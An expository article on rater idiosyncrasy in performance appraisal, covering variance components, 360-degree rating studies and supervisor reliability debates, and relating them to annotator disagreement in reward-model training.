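# Rater idiosyncrasy in performance appraisal and what it implies for learning rewards from annotators

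## How a rating divides into the rated, the rater and noise

Performance appraisal is the practice of scoring employees on how well they do their jobs. Supervisors usually give the scores, and in some organizations colleagues do too. Employers use the scores to guide employees' development and to make decisions about staff. Psychologists use them to check whether a hiring test picks good workers. Both uses depend on the score describing the employee, but researchers have worried for more than a century that much of it describes the rater. That part is usually called rater idiosyncrasy.

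AI developers now collect similar judgments. An annotator, a person whose judgments are used to train or test an AI system, reads a prompt and one or more responses, then scores the responses or picks the better one. People cannot judge every response that a system produces in training, so developers first fit a reward model, which learns from the collected judgments to score any response. They then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. Because the reward model learns from annotators' judgments, it can pick up their peculiarities along with their good sense. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference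 data are judgments made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

"Rater" means either a supervisor or an annotator. The ratee is the employee being rated; in annotation, the response is rated instead. "Item" can mean either the ratee or the response.

### One equation for both settings

A single equation describes a score in either setting:

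rating = average + quality of the item + leniency of the rater + rater-by-item interaction + noise

In symbols, for rater $r$ and item $i$:

$$Y_{ri} = \mu + q_i + l_r + (ql)_{ri} + e_{ri}$$

The equation belongs to generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. An older theory treated every score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error by cause, as Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*. *Generalizability Theory* (Verhelst, 2004), a guide for language examiners, uses the same five terms for test takers and test questions. If raters replace the questions, the equation describes an appraisal, and it fits annotation just as well. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) applies this kind of split to people's ratings of the emojis that language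 models produced for a set of sentences.

Suppose three raters each score three responses from 0 to 10.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Rater 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Response's average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The nine ratings average 6, which is the first term of the equation. Response A averages 8, so its quality is +2, while B's is 0 and C's is −2. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. The right-hand column shows that it is +1 for Rater 1, 0 for Rater 2 and −1 for Rater 3, who is severe.

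If nothing else mattered, Rater 3 would have given Response A a 7, which is 6 + 2 − 1. The actual score is 5, and the two-point difference is interaction and noise combined. Rater 3 may dislike something about A that the others don't mind, which would be interaction, or may have misread it, which would be noise. Verhelst's example of an interaction is a rater who is "especially lenient with Mary", though such a rater may be strict with everyone else.

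All three raters gave Response B a 6, but their agreement is only apparent, because a 6 is a low score for Rater 1 and the highest score Rater 3 gave to any response. Rater 3 prefers B to A, while the other two prefer A by a wide margin. Leniency alone cannot produce that reversal, because it shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount. This is why Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reads a large interaction component as a sign that raters rank the same people differently.

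"Quality" here means the amount by which an item would beat the average if every rater who might have judged it did so. If all of those raters are biased toward confident prose, that bias counts as quality, and a confident wrong answer scores well on it. Comparing raters with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), a review of the appraisal literature, repeats an old warning that a rating scale may owe its apparent reliability to bias.

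### Variance components

The variance of each term over many raters and items, called a variance component, measures how much that term matters. If the terms are uncorrelated, the components add up to the total variance of single ratings, and researchers usually report each as a percentage of that total.

Subtracting the average, the quality and the leniency from each cell of the table leaves +1, −1 and 0 for Rater 1; +1, 0 and −1 for Rater 2; and −2, +1 and +1 for Rater 3. The squares of these leftovers sum to 10. Because every row and column must sum to zero, only four of the nine leftovers are free to vary, so their variance is 10/4, or 2.5.

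The responses' average ratings (8, 6 and 4) have a variance of 4. Some of that would arise even if the responses were equally good, because an average of three ratings still carries a third of the leftover variance, about 0.83. Subtracting it leaves 3.17 for quality. The raters' averages (7, 6 and 5) have a variance of 1, and the same subtraction leaves 0.17 for leniency. Out of a total of 5.83, quality accounts for 54%, leniency for 3%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 43%. Rater 3 averaged two points lower than Rater 1, but with only three ratings each, most of that gap could come from which responses they happened to like. Nine ratings are far too few to trust any of these figures, and a real study runs the same calculation on hundreds or thousands.

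### Leniency and halo

Psychologists named these effects decades before they had the equation. Saal and colleagues trace "lenient" to a paper of 1929 and "severe" to one of 1931, and they show that later researchers measured leniency in ways that can contradict each other. Some compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, while others looked for differences between raters' averages. If half the raters score everything high and the other half score everything low, the average sits at the midpoint, which suggests no leniency, even though the raters differ enormously. In the equation, only differences between raters count as leniency, and generosity that every rater shares is part of the average.

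Halo is a general impression that pulls one rater's scores on different qualities together. Edward Thorndike published the landmark paper on it in 1920. A supervisor who admires an employee may mark that employee up on punctuality, planning and teamwork alike, with little thought about each. When there is only one overall score, the admiration is part of the interaction term. When there are several scores, researchers can look for the idiosyncratic rater effect, which is the variance that all of one rater's scores for a ratee share with each other but not with other raters' scores. This effect mixes the rater's own view of the ratee with the rater's leniency, because leniency also raises all of those scores.

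Close scores on different qualities don't prove halo, since some employees really are good at everything. Researchers also haven't agreed on what the rater-by-ratee interaction means. Saal and colleagues found that researchers used it as an index of halo in some papers and of disagreement between raters in others.

### One rater, ten raters

In an invented example, the variance components sum to 100: quality 30, leniency 20, interaction 30 and noise 20. Each response gets one rating, from whichever rater is available. Quality accounts for 30 of the 100 units of variance, so the generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance in a score that would recur with new raters, is 0.30.

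Averaging improves it. If ten raters judge each response, the quality term stays whole, because all ten are looking at the same response. Leniency, interaction and noise differ from rater to rater and partly cancel. The variance of an average of $k$ uncorrelated quantities is the variance of one of them divided by $k$, so the 70 units that depend on the rater shrink to 7. The coefficient becomes 30/(30 + 7), or about 0.81. For $k$ raters:

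$$G_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{q}}{\sigma^2_{q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{l} + \sigma^2_{ql} + \sigma^2_{e}}{k}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance component of the term in its subscript. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) gives the same formula for the average of $k$ ratings, with interaction and noise combined in one term.

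Whether leniency belongs in that denominator depends on who rates what and how the scores are used. If the same ten people rate every response, a severe rater lowers all the averages equally, so leniency can be left out when only the ranking matters. If different people rate each response, one response may draw three severe raters and another three lenient ones, so leniency distorts the ranking and has to be counted. It also counts whenever scores are compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark.

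| Raters per response | Different raters for each response | Same raters for every response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Brennan calls the version without leniency a "generalizability coefficient" and the version with it a "dependability coefficient", while Verhelst speaks of generalizability coefficients for relative and for absolute decisions. Real organizations tend to fall between the two columns. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) points out that raters and ratees at work are often neither fully crossed, with everyone rating everyone, nor neatly separate. An annotation project that divides responses among a pool of people has the same structure. For such cases, ten Hove and colleagues count only a fraction of the leniency variance as error, and the fraction grows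 as the overlap between raters shrinks.

Each added rater improves reliability less than the one before. With different raters for each response, ten raters are enough to pass 0.80, but reaching 0.90 takes twenty-one. The formula does not include the number of responses, so scoring ten thousand responses instead of a hundred gives a better estimate of the components but does not make the average score of any one response more reliable.

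### Judging the same thing twice

Interrater reliability is the correlation between two raters' ratings of the same items. In the invented example it is 30/(30 + 30 + 20), or 0.375, which is the top figure in the right-hand column before rounding. Leniency does not affect it, because adding a constant to all of one rater's scores leaves the correlation unchanged.

Intrarater reliability is one rater's consistency. Researchers sometimes measure it across different questions about the same ratee, where halo inflates it. It is more informative when the rater judges the same thing twice. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* compares interrater and intrarater reliability for ten dimensions of job performance. In the example, when a rater scores every response a second time, the quality and the interaction stay the same and only the noise changes. The correlation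 between the two rounds is (30 + 30)/(30 + 30 + 20), or 0.75. The same components can therefore make raters look fairly consistent with themselves but quite inconsistent with each other.

Interaction can't be separated from noise unless raters score the same items a second time. Both terms have the same two subscripts, one for the rater and one for the item, so a single score in each cell gives only their sum. Rater 3, for example, scored Response A two points low. If Rater 3 scores A again next week, having forgotten the first score, and is again two points low, the dislike is probably real. If the new score is 7, the first was probably a slip. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues distinguish random error in a response from transient error, which comes from a rater's mood or mental state on the day. The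 delay matters because two scores given in one sitting share the same transient error, which will then look like a settled opinion.

Anyone who only wants a reliable average over many raters can ignore the distinction between interaction and noise, because both shrink as $k$ grows and only their sum enters the formula. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to save money by asking one rater repeatedly. Ten judgments from one rater cut the noise from 20 to 2 but leave that rater's leniency and interaction unchanged, so the coefficient rises only from 0.30 to 30/82, or about 0.37, compared with 0.81 for ten judgments from ten raters.

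### From scores to choices

Annotators often choose between two responses instead of scoring them. Comparisons are simple to collect, and they suit a standard rule, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other. Lambert writes it in this form, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of responses $i$ and $j$:

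$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

Training a reward model applies this rule in reverse, inferring the unknown scores from choices the annotators have already made. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It scores both responses in a pair, and training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 annotators picked response $i$, the best fit scores $i$ about one point above the other response.

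The score $r_i$ depends on the response but not on the annotator. A 73 to 27 split therefore gives $i$ the same lead over $j$ whether every annotator would pick $i$ about 73% of the time or 73 annotators firmly prefer $i$ and 27 firmly prefer $j$. In the rating equation, inconsistency within each annotator is noise, and firm disagreement between annotators is interaction.

Arithmetic can't determine whether interaction should be treated as noise, because that depends on what the ratings are for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two supervisors, one of whom has mostly seen an employee deal with clients while the other has seen the same employee manage logistics. Their scores may differ because the employee's performance differs, in which case averaging them obscures two accurate reports. Similarly, an annotator's steady preference for short answers is an error if the aim is to predict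 what the average person prefers, but it is what should be measured if the aim is to serve that annotator. Anyone applying a lesson from appraisal to reward models first needs evidence of which of these terms is large in each setting, and must use the purpose of the ratings to decide which of them is error.

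## Managers rated by seven people: the finding that the rater outweighs the rated

In 1920 Edward Thorndike complained that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". He was describing halo.

The complaint leaves open whether the general impression comes from the person being rated or from the rater. An impression shared by everybody who works with a manager is probably about the manager, whereas impressions that differ from one rater to the next are mostly about the raters. Researchers can find out which is the case by having several people rate the same manager. By the late 1990s many companies were collecting such ratings through 360-degree feedback, in which a manager's bosses, peers and subordinates, and usually the manager too, fill in the same questionnaire about the manager. Employers mainly use the results to help managers improve. They go to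 the expense of asking so many people because they assume that people in different positions notice different things. Researchers who tested that assumption found that most of the variance in the scores was associated with the individual rater.

### Why each position needs two raters

Mount, Judge and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings* that with only one boss rating each manager, researchers can't separate what bosses in general think from what that particular boss thinks. Earlier researchers had usually taken one rater from each position, or had averaged several into one. They found that a boss's scores for a manager resembled one another much more than they resembled a peer's scores, and they interpreted this as a source effect, meaning a view that raters in one position share and other raters don't.

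Suppose a boss scores a manager high on everything and a peer scores the same manager low. Bosses may see only the finished reports, while peers put up with the missed deadlines behind them, or this boss may just like the manager. If another boss also gives high scores, bosses probably see something that peers miss. If the other boss gives low scores, the first boss's high scores reflect a personal view of the manager.

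In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues raise the same problem with Kraiger and Teachout's 1990 work. Kraiger and Teachout attributed about 34% of the variance to the rater's position, but an unknown part of that came from individual raters, whose effect they could not estimate with their design.

Mount and colleagues analyzed ratings of 2,350 managers in a development program. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers rated themselves. Each rater scored three broad qualities (administrative skill, human relations, and technical skill and motivation), so each manager received 21 scores.

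They used confirmatory factor analysis to find out what influenced the scores. In this method, researchers list the unseen influences, or factors, that they suspect and specify which scores each one may affect. Software then estimates the strength of each factor and calculates the correlations between scores that the factors would produce. The researchers prefer the set of factors whose predicted correlations come closest to those in the data.

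The best of the five models that Mount and colleagues tried had ten factors, three for the qualities and seven for the individual raters. A model with one factor for each position fit much worse. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, later refitted both models to the same data. The typical gap between predicted and actual correlations was 0.14 for the model with positions and 0.02 for the model with individuals. Mount and colleagues concluded that two peers agree no better than a peer and a boss, and even suggested that managers should see each rater's scores separately.

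### The rater's share in three studies

Hoffman and colleagues report that Mount's team assigned 72% of the variance to individual raters, though they give 71% in another passage. The figure isn't comparable with the later ones because the ten-factor model allows the rater factors to correlate. If all seven raters correctly saw that a manager was excellent, their common opinion would still count toward the rater factors, and so toward the 72%. When Hoffman and colleagues split the rater factors for the same managers into an individual part and a part shared within each position, they got 49% and 25%. Those add up to 74%, close to Mount's figure. The 72% therefore includes more than the variance that belongs to one rater alone.

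Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, separated five influences on managers' ratings: the manager's general performance, performance on the particular quality being rated, the individual rater, the rater's position, and random error. They used two data sets, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers, with seven raters for each manager. Individual raters accounted for 62% of the variance in one set and 53% in the other, or about 58% on average. In both sets, this was more than twice the share explained by the managers' performance, general and specific together, which was 21% and 25%.

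Hoffman and colleagues used Mount's published correlations and added a sample almost ten times as large, with 22,420 managers from many organizations. These managers had volunteered for a development program run by the Center for Creative Leadership, an American training organization. Raters answered 115 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped most of the answers into three qualities: leadership, the technical side of management, and dealings with people.

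Individual raters accounted for 49% of the variance in ratings of Mount's managers and 62% in the new sample, which average to the 55% that Hoffman and colleagues report. The 62% includes the managers' ratings of themselves, while the 49% appears to leave them out. Treating both samples the same way changes the average only slightly, to 54% without self-ratings or 58% with them.

The three studies are not independent confirmations, because Hoffman and colleagues reused Mount's data. Scullen and colleagues analyzed two data sets, and one of them may well cover the same people as Mount's. One of the two has 2,350 managers, as Mount's does, and one used Mount's questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues, however, describe both sets as additional. The sample of 22,420 managers is the best check on the other results.

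### Working out the shares by hand

Factor analysis can look like a black box, but three average correlations are enough to get most of the result. In the large sample, they were:

- 0.81 between two scores from the same rater for different qualities
- 0.21 between two scores from different raters for the same quality
- 0.15 between two scores from different raters for different qualities

A boss's score for a manager's technical skill strongly predicted the same boss's score for how the manager dealt with people, but it was a poor predictor of how anyone else rated the manager's technical skill.

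To turn the correlations into shares, rescale every score so that its variance is 1, and write the score that rater $r$ gave manager $m$ on quality $d$ as a sum of four uncorrelated parts:

$$Y_{mrd} = g_m + s_{md} + h_{mr} + e_{mrd}$$

Here $g_m$ is the manager's general performance as all raters see it, $s_{md}$ is what raters agree on about the manager's performance on this particular quality, $h_{mr}$ is this rater's own overall view of the manager, and $e_{mrd}$ is the remainder. The variances of the four parts are $G$, $S$, $H$ and $E$. Because each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores equals the variance of the parts they share.

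Two scores from different raters for different qualities have only $g_m$ in common. If the raters differ but the quality is the same, the scores also share $s_{md}$. If the rater is the same but the qualities differ, they share $g_m$ and $h_{mr}$. This gives three equations:

$$G = 0.15 \qquad G + S = 0.21 \qquad G + H = 0.81$$

Subtraction gives $S = 0.06$ and $H = 0.66$. The four parts add up to 1, so the remainder $E$ is 0.13. About two-thirds of the variance therefore comes from the individual rater, and about a fifth from everything the raters agree on.

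The corresponding correlations for Mount's managers were 0.75, 0.28 and 0.18. The same steps give 0.57 for the rater, 0.10 for the quality, 0.18 for general performance and 0.15 for the remainder. The table shows both calculations beside the shares from Hoffman and colleagues' full model.

| Share of variance (%) | By hand, 22,420 managers | Full model, 22,420 managers | By hand, 2,350 managers | Full model, 2,350 managers |
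|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rater | 66 | 62 | 57 | 49 |
| Rater's position | – | 19 | – | 25 |
| General performance | 15 | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Performance on the quality | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Remainder | 13 | 12 | 15 | 17 |

(The model's columns add up to slightly more than 100, mainly because the row for position leaves out self-ratings.)

For the large sample, the two methods agree within four points on the rater, the quality and the remainder. They disagree about general performance because the hand calculation has no term for position. Seven raters make 21 pairs, and in only three do both raters hold the same position. In the averages, a view that only bosses share therefore looks almost the same as a view that one boss holds alone, and most of it ends up in the rater's 66%. The hand calculation counts anything that bosses, peers and subordinates all agree on as general performance,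 whereas Hoffman and colleagues attribute most of that agreement to the positions.

### The dispute over position: 8% or 22%

Scullen and colleagues attributed about 8% of the variance to the rater's position on average, and found no such effect for peers. Hoffman and colleagues estimated 22%. The size of the effect matters to companies because giving a manager separate average scores from peers and subordinates implies that the two groups see the manager's performance differently.

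In the large sample, when the scores were for different qualities, the average raw correlation was about 0.25 between two bosses' scores, about 0.20 between a boss's and a peer's, and about 0.16 between a boss's and a subordinate's. Sharing a position does bring bosses' scores closer together. The correlation between two subordinates' scores was also 0.25, but between two peers' scores it was only about 0.19, no higher than between a peer's and a boss's, which fits what Scullen and colleagues found.

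Hoffman and colleagues argue that Mount's team didn't fairly test whether a rater's position matters. The losing model used one factor for both bosses, as if their impressions of the manager were identical. Its failure shows that the two impressions differ, but they may still have something in common. Hoffman's team therefore gave each rater a separate factor, then added a higher-level factor for whatever the impressions of two bosses, two peers or two subordinates have in common.

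In the large sample, a boss's overall impression accounted for about 77% of the variance in that boss's scores. About 27% of the variance in the impression was common to the two bosses, so the effect of position was 21% of the variance in scores (27% of 77%). The other 56% was specific to the individual boss. This version fitted the data as well as Mount's ten factors did, with fewer parameters to estimate.

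Scullen and colleagues had used another kind of model, called correlated uniqueness, which has no factor for each rater's impression. It explains as much of the ratings as possible by the manager's general performance and performance on each quality, then lets whatever remains in one rater's scores correlate. Hoffman and colleagues cite mathematical and empirical work showing that when raters' impressions are strong and overlap, this model attributes part of the overlap to the person being rated. In their view, this is why Scullen's team found so much general performance (about 14%, against 3.5% in their own model) and so little effect of the rater's position.

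The bias may be real, but much of the dispute is about what to call the agreement. The position factors of Hoffman and colleagues overlap heavily, with correlations of 0.86 between bosses and peers, 0.69 between peers and subordinates, and 0.55 between bosses and subordinates, for an average of 0.70. If all three groups share roughly 70% of the 22 points, then about 15 points are common to everyone and about 7 are specific to a position, which is nearly the 8% of Scullen and colleagues. The 15 common points could just as well be counted as general performance, which is roughly how Scullen's team counted them.

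Hoffman and colleagues add up everything that raters agree on, whatever it is called, and get 31% of the variance in ratings for Scullen's data and 32% for their own. The dispute hardly affects the individual rater's share, which is 58% for Scullen's data and 55% for theirs.

There is some evidence that raters' positions carry distinct information. Hoffman and Woehr (2009), in *Disentangling the Meaning of Multisource Performance Rating Source and Dimension Factors*, compared position factors with managers' results on personality tests, intelligence tests and simulated management exercises. The factors for different positions correlated differently with these measures, which would be hard to explain if the factors were only artifacts of the rating method.

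### Samples in which the rater mattered less

By contrast, Jackson and colleagues found that managers' general performance accounted for more of the variance than individual raters did in two samples from the United Kingdom. The first had 392 managers at a manufacturing company and 1,495 raters, and the second had 342 managers from several industries and 2,636 raters. The researchers knew which rater had given each score, so they counted a boss who rated several managers as one person throughout. When they averaged the answers into a score for each quality, all the effects involving individual raters together accounted for 17% of the variance in the first sample and 6% in the second, while the managers' general performance accounted for 27% and 38%.

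Part of the contrast arises because Jackson and colleagues counted differences between the average scores that raters in each position gave, for instance if peers as a group were more generous than bosses. Such differences don't affect correlations. Leaving them out raises the share of individual raters only to about 23% and 7%, still far below 55%.

Jackson and colleagues also criticize how Hoffman's team prepared the data. Hoffman's team picked two raters at random from each position and labeled them 1 and 2, so another draw might have given a different result, and the labels hid any overlap between the raters of different managers. But with 22,420 managers, another draw would barely change the averages. The gap between 0.81 and 0.21 is also present before any model is fitted. The British raters probably did agree with each other more, though the reasons are not known. Jackson's team had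 only a few hundred managers, which is not many for a model that estimates 17 or 19 separate effects at once. The 55% is best treated as typical of large development programs of this kind, and other organizations may be well below it.

Estimates of the managers' own share have varied less. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, conclude from this literature that 20 to 30% of the variance in ratings is due to the person being rated. Even Hoffman's results fit that range, because adding 7% for the separate qualities and the 15 points that all positions have in common to the 3.5% for general performance gives about 26%.

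The rater's share of the variance also depends on whether a score is a single answer or an average of many. Hoffman and colleagues used averages over many questions, which removes most of the noise in single answers. Greguras and Robie, whose 1998 results Jackson and colleagues tabulate, analyzed supervisors' answers question by question. Individual raters accounted for 28% of the variance, while 44% was noise mixed with raters' reactions to particular questions. An annotator's one overall score for a response is more like a single answer than an average over a 115-question questionnaire, so the share of noise in annotation could be much larger than the 13% in the hand calculation.

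### Different raters for every manager

The 55% is hard to apply elsewhere, mainly because each manager had a different set of raters. The hand calculation therefore uses a single term, $h_{mr}$, for both leniency and the rater-by-item interaction, which here is the rater's particular view of one manager. The full model doesn't separate them either.

Suppose a boss gives a manager 4.5 on all three qualities, while the other raters give about 3.5. The boss may give everyone 4.5, or may give most people 3.5 and think this manager is exceptional. Both explanations predict the same scores for this manager, so we could tell them apart only from the boss's ratings of other managers. Some bosses in the large sample may have rated several managers, but the analysis had no record of who they were.

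Differences in leniency make the idiosyncratic share in these figures larger. Leniency doesn't affect the correlation between two raters who both score every item, but here the column of scores labeled "boss 1" contains thousands of different bosses, some lenient and some severe, so leniency varies from row to row. It raises or lowers all three of a boss's scores together, which increases the correlation within each rater. A boss's leniency doesn't affect the other raters' scores, so it also lowers the correlation between raters.

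Transient error, such as a bad mood on the day, has the same effect. Raters presumably filled in the questionnaire in one sitting, and nobody asked them to repeat it a month later, so the 55% includes some effects of passing moods as well as settled opinions.

A rater's workplace can also affect the ratings. Ellington and Wilson (2017), in *The Performance Appraisal Milieu*, studied supervisors' ratings in a large state law enforcement agency, where each supervisor rated a different group of officers. They concluded that much of what researchers interpret as rater idiosyncrasy may reflect the rater's unit. Supervisors in one unit may habitually score generously, or the unit may simply have better officers. In the studies with seven raters, a shared habit of generous scoring could have the opposite effect. If everyone around a manager scores generously, all the scores that manager receives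 rise together, and the increase appears in the analysis as good performance.

The best available hint about how the idiosyncratic share divides between leniency and interaction comes from a 2015 study by O'Neill and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues include in their comparison. Leniency accounted for 23% of the variance, interaction for 25%, and the ratees' general performance for 23%. If the study had not separated the two rater terms, they would have appeared as a single idiosyncratic share of 48%, not far below the figures from the studies with seven raters.

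If the 55% divides in about the same way, a little over half of it is the rater's own view of the particular manager, which can change how managers rank, and the rest is only how generously the rater scores. That split is uncertain because O'Neill and colleagues did not estimate the effect of the rater's position. Part of their 25% may be a view that other raters in the same position share.

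## Supervisor ratings: is disagreement between raters error or information?

Usually only an employee's direct supervisor rates their performance. To find out how far to trust such a rating, researchers look for workplaces where two supervisors rated the same people, and correlate the two sets of ratings. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) averaged these correlations across 40 studies of overall performance and found a mean interrater reliability of 0.52. About half the variance in one supervisor's ratings is therefore common to both supervisors, and psychologists have argued ever since about what the other half is.

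### What the 0.52 is for

Psychologists use the 0.52 mainly to correct the results of hiring research. They judge a hiring test by how well its scores correlate with later performance ratings, and errors in the ratings make that correlation smaller than it would be with a perfect measure of performance. To compensate, they divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

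Jackson and colleagues (2022) apply the formula to published results. Across 93 samples, for example, cognitive ability tests had an average correlation of 0.29 with ratings. Dividing by 0.72, the square root of 0.52, gives 0.40, so the share of variance the tests appear to explain rises from 8% to 16%.

The formula assumes that a rating is true performance plus an error unrelated to the test. Using 0.52 as the reliability counts everything that two supervisors don't share as part of that error, including leniency and each supervisor's own view of the employee. Foster and colleagues explain that the corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict the average rating from an infinite number of raters chosen in the same way as those in the study.

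### The exchange of 2000

Murphy and DeShon argued against this practice in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000). Supervisors may disagree because they have different relationships with the employee, see the employee from different positions, or have political motives. Murphy and DeShon found "no clear justification" for treating all such disagreement as unreliability by default. They also showed that the correlation between raters can be too low, for instance if each supervisor reports accurately on a different part of the job, or too high if supervisors share a mistake, such as a bias against some group of employees.

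Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that interrater reliability was the only appropriate coefficient for the correction. In their view it removes four kinds of error: leniency, halo, random slips and transient error. They called their critics' conclusion radical because it would rule out the standard measurement models for job ratings and the field's other measures.

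Murphy and DeShon replied in the same journal issue with *Progress in psychometrics*, where they listed the arguments against their position. One was that researchers should evaluate ratings with the parallel test model, which treats two supervisors like two versions of the same exam. The model assumes that both supervisors measure the same true score, with errors that are equally large and uncorrelated. Under these assumptions, the correlation between their ratings equals the share of variance that comes from the true score. But supervisors, unlike two versions of an exam, aren't designed to be interchangeable.

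Schmidt and colleagues also argued that reliability and validity are different things, and here they have a good point. A supervisor who has only seen an employee deal with clients may judge that work perfectly, but this narrow knowledge makes the supervisor's score alone a less dependable guide to the whole job. An employer who wants to know about the whole job also needs other supervisors' scores, and averaging them is a sensible way to combine what each has seen. But if the employer is filling a client-facing post, a contrary score from a second supervisor who saw only warehouse work is no reason to doubt the client supervisor's score.

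There is some evidence that raters disagree partly because they see different behavior. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Burke and colleagues on fields such as health care and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time. The provisional estimate of interrater reliability in these designs is about 0.80, compared with 0.52 for supervisor ratings. If nothing else differed, more than half of the disagreement between supervisors would come from their having seen different behavior. Other things surely differ, including the jobs and the behavior that raters judge, so the comparison gives only a hint.

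### Separating leniency from a supervisor's own view

Neither side in 2000 could say how the rater's half of the variance divided between leniency and interaction. Jackson and colleagues estimated the split in 2022 by returning to their two British samples and analyzing the supervisors separately. In the first sample, from the manufacturing company, 244 supervisors rated the managers, about two per manager. Some supervisors rated several managers, which made it possible to separate leniency from interaction.

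The table shows the shares for four kinds of score. Supervisors answered about 16 questions on each of four qualities, such as teamwork.

| Share of variance (%) | One supervisor, one question | One supervisor, one quality | Two supervisors, one quality | Two supervisors, all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's general performance | 14 | 29 | 44 | 50 |
| Supervisor's own view of the manager | 16 | 34 | 26 | 29 |
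| Leniency | 10 | 22 | 17 | 19 |
| Noise and smaller effects | 60 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Reliability across supervisors | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Averaging over questions removes mostly noise, so the shares of the supervisor's own view and of leniency double between the first column and the second. They shrink only when a second supervisor's ratings are added. In every column, the share of the supervisor's own view is about one and a half times that of leniency, so adjusting each supervisor's scores for leniency would remove about two-fifths of the combined effect. Ratings from colleagues, subordinates and other stakeholders divided in much the same way.

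Most supervisors in the second sample rated too few people for the researchers to separate leniency from the supervisor's own view. Together, these two made up 39 to 51% of the variance, depending on how the researchers averaged the scores, and general performance made up 28 to 46%.

Jackson and colleagues' components imply a reliability of only about 0.33 for a single supervisor's overall score, so these supervisors agreed much less than the usual estimate of 0.52 suggests. Jackson and colleagues regard their highest reliability, 0.50, as consistent with that earlier estimate, but their figure is for the average of two supervisors, while the 0.52 is for one.

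### Reclassifying a third of the rater variance

If some of the rater variance is real information about the manager, these reliabilities are too low. To estimate by how much, Jackson and colleagues needed to know what fraction of the rater variance was valid. No study of supervisors had measured this, so they used a figure from assessment centers, where trained assessors score candidates on several simulated exercises. Two studies had found that 34% and 38% of the variance in those scores came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others.

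The researchers used these figures to estimate how well supervisors pick up real differences between work settings, and reclassified 34% or 38% of the systematic rater variance as valid. For the overall score in the first sample, effects involving supervisors made up about 50% of the variance, apart from noise. Counting 38% of that as valid adds 19 percentage points, which raises the reliability from 0.50 to 0.69. Counting 34% raises it to 0.67. In the second sample, the reliability rises from 0.49 to 0.66.

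There is very little support for using the borrowed fraction here. In the assessment centers, it was the share of total variance that came from candidates' scores varying between exercises, which the researchers had already separated from the effects of individual assessors. It doesn't measure how much of the disagreement between two assessors is justified, let alone between two supervisors. Assessment center exercises are also designed to differ, whereas two supervisors in one company may see much the same work.

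The calculation also counts a third or more of leniency as valid, which is hard to defend because a supervisor's tendency to rate everyone generously reflects nothing specific about any one manager. Applying the fraction only to supervisors' own views of particular managers would raise the reliability to between 0.60 and 0.62.

Jackson and colleagues present their figures as a theoretical estimate and describe an experiment that could replace them. Every rater would judge the same employees in each of several work settings. Differences between settings would then count as information about the employee, and differences between raters as unreliability. We know that supervisors' own views are a large component of the ratings, but until someone runs this experiment, we won't know how much of that component is insight.

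### Why newer estimates reach 0.65

Two recent meta-analyses put the reliability of a single supervisor's rating well above 0.52 without reclassifying anything. In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) object that many earlier studies correlated a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior leader, who may hardly know the employee. A low correlation between them partly reflects the leader's ignorance, and most employers want to know how reliable the direct supervisor is. Speer and colleagues found 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, and the average correlation was 0.65. It was 0.60 for ratings that organizations collected for their own use and 0.67 for those collected for research.

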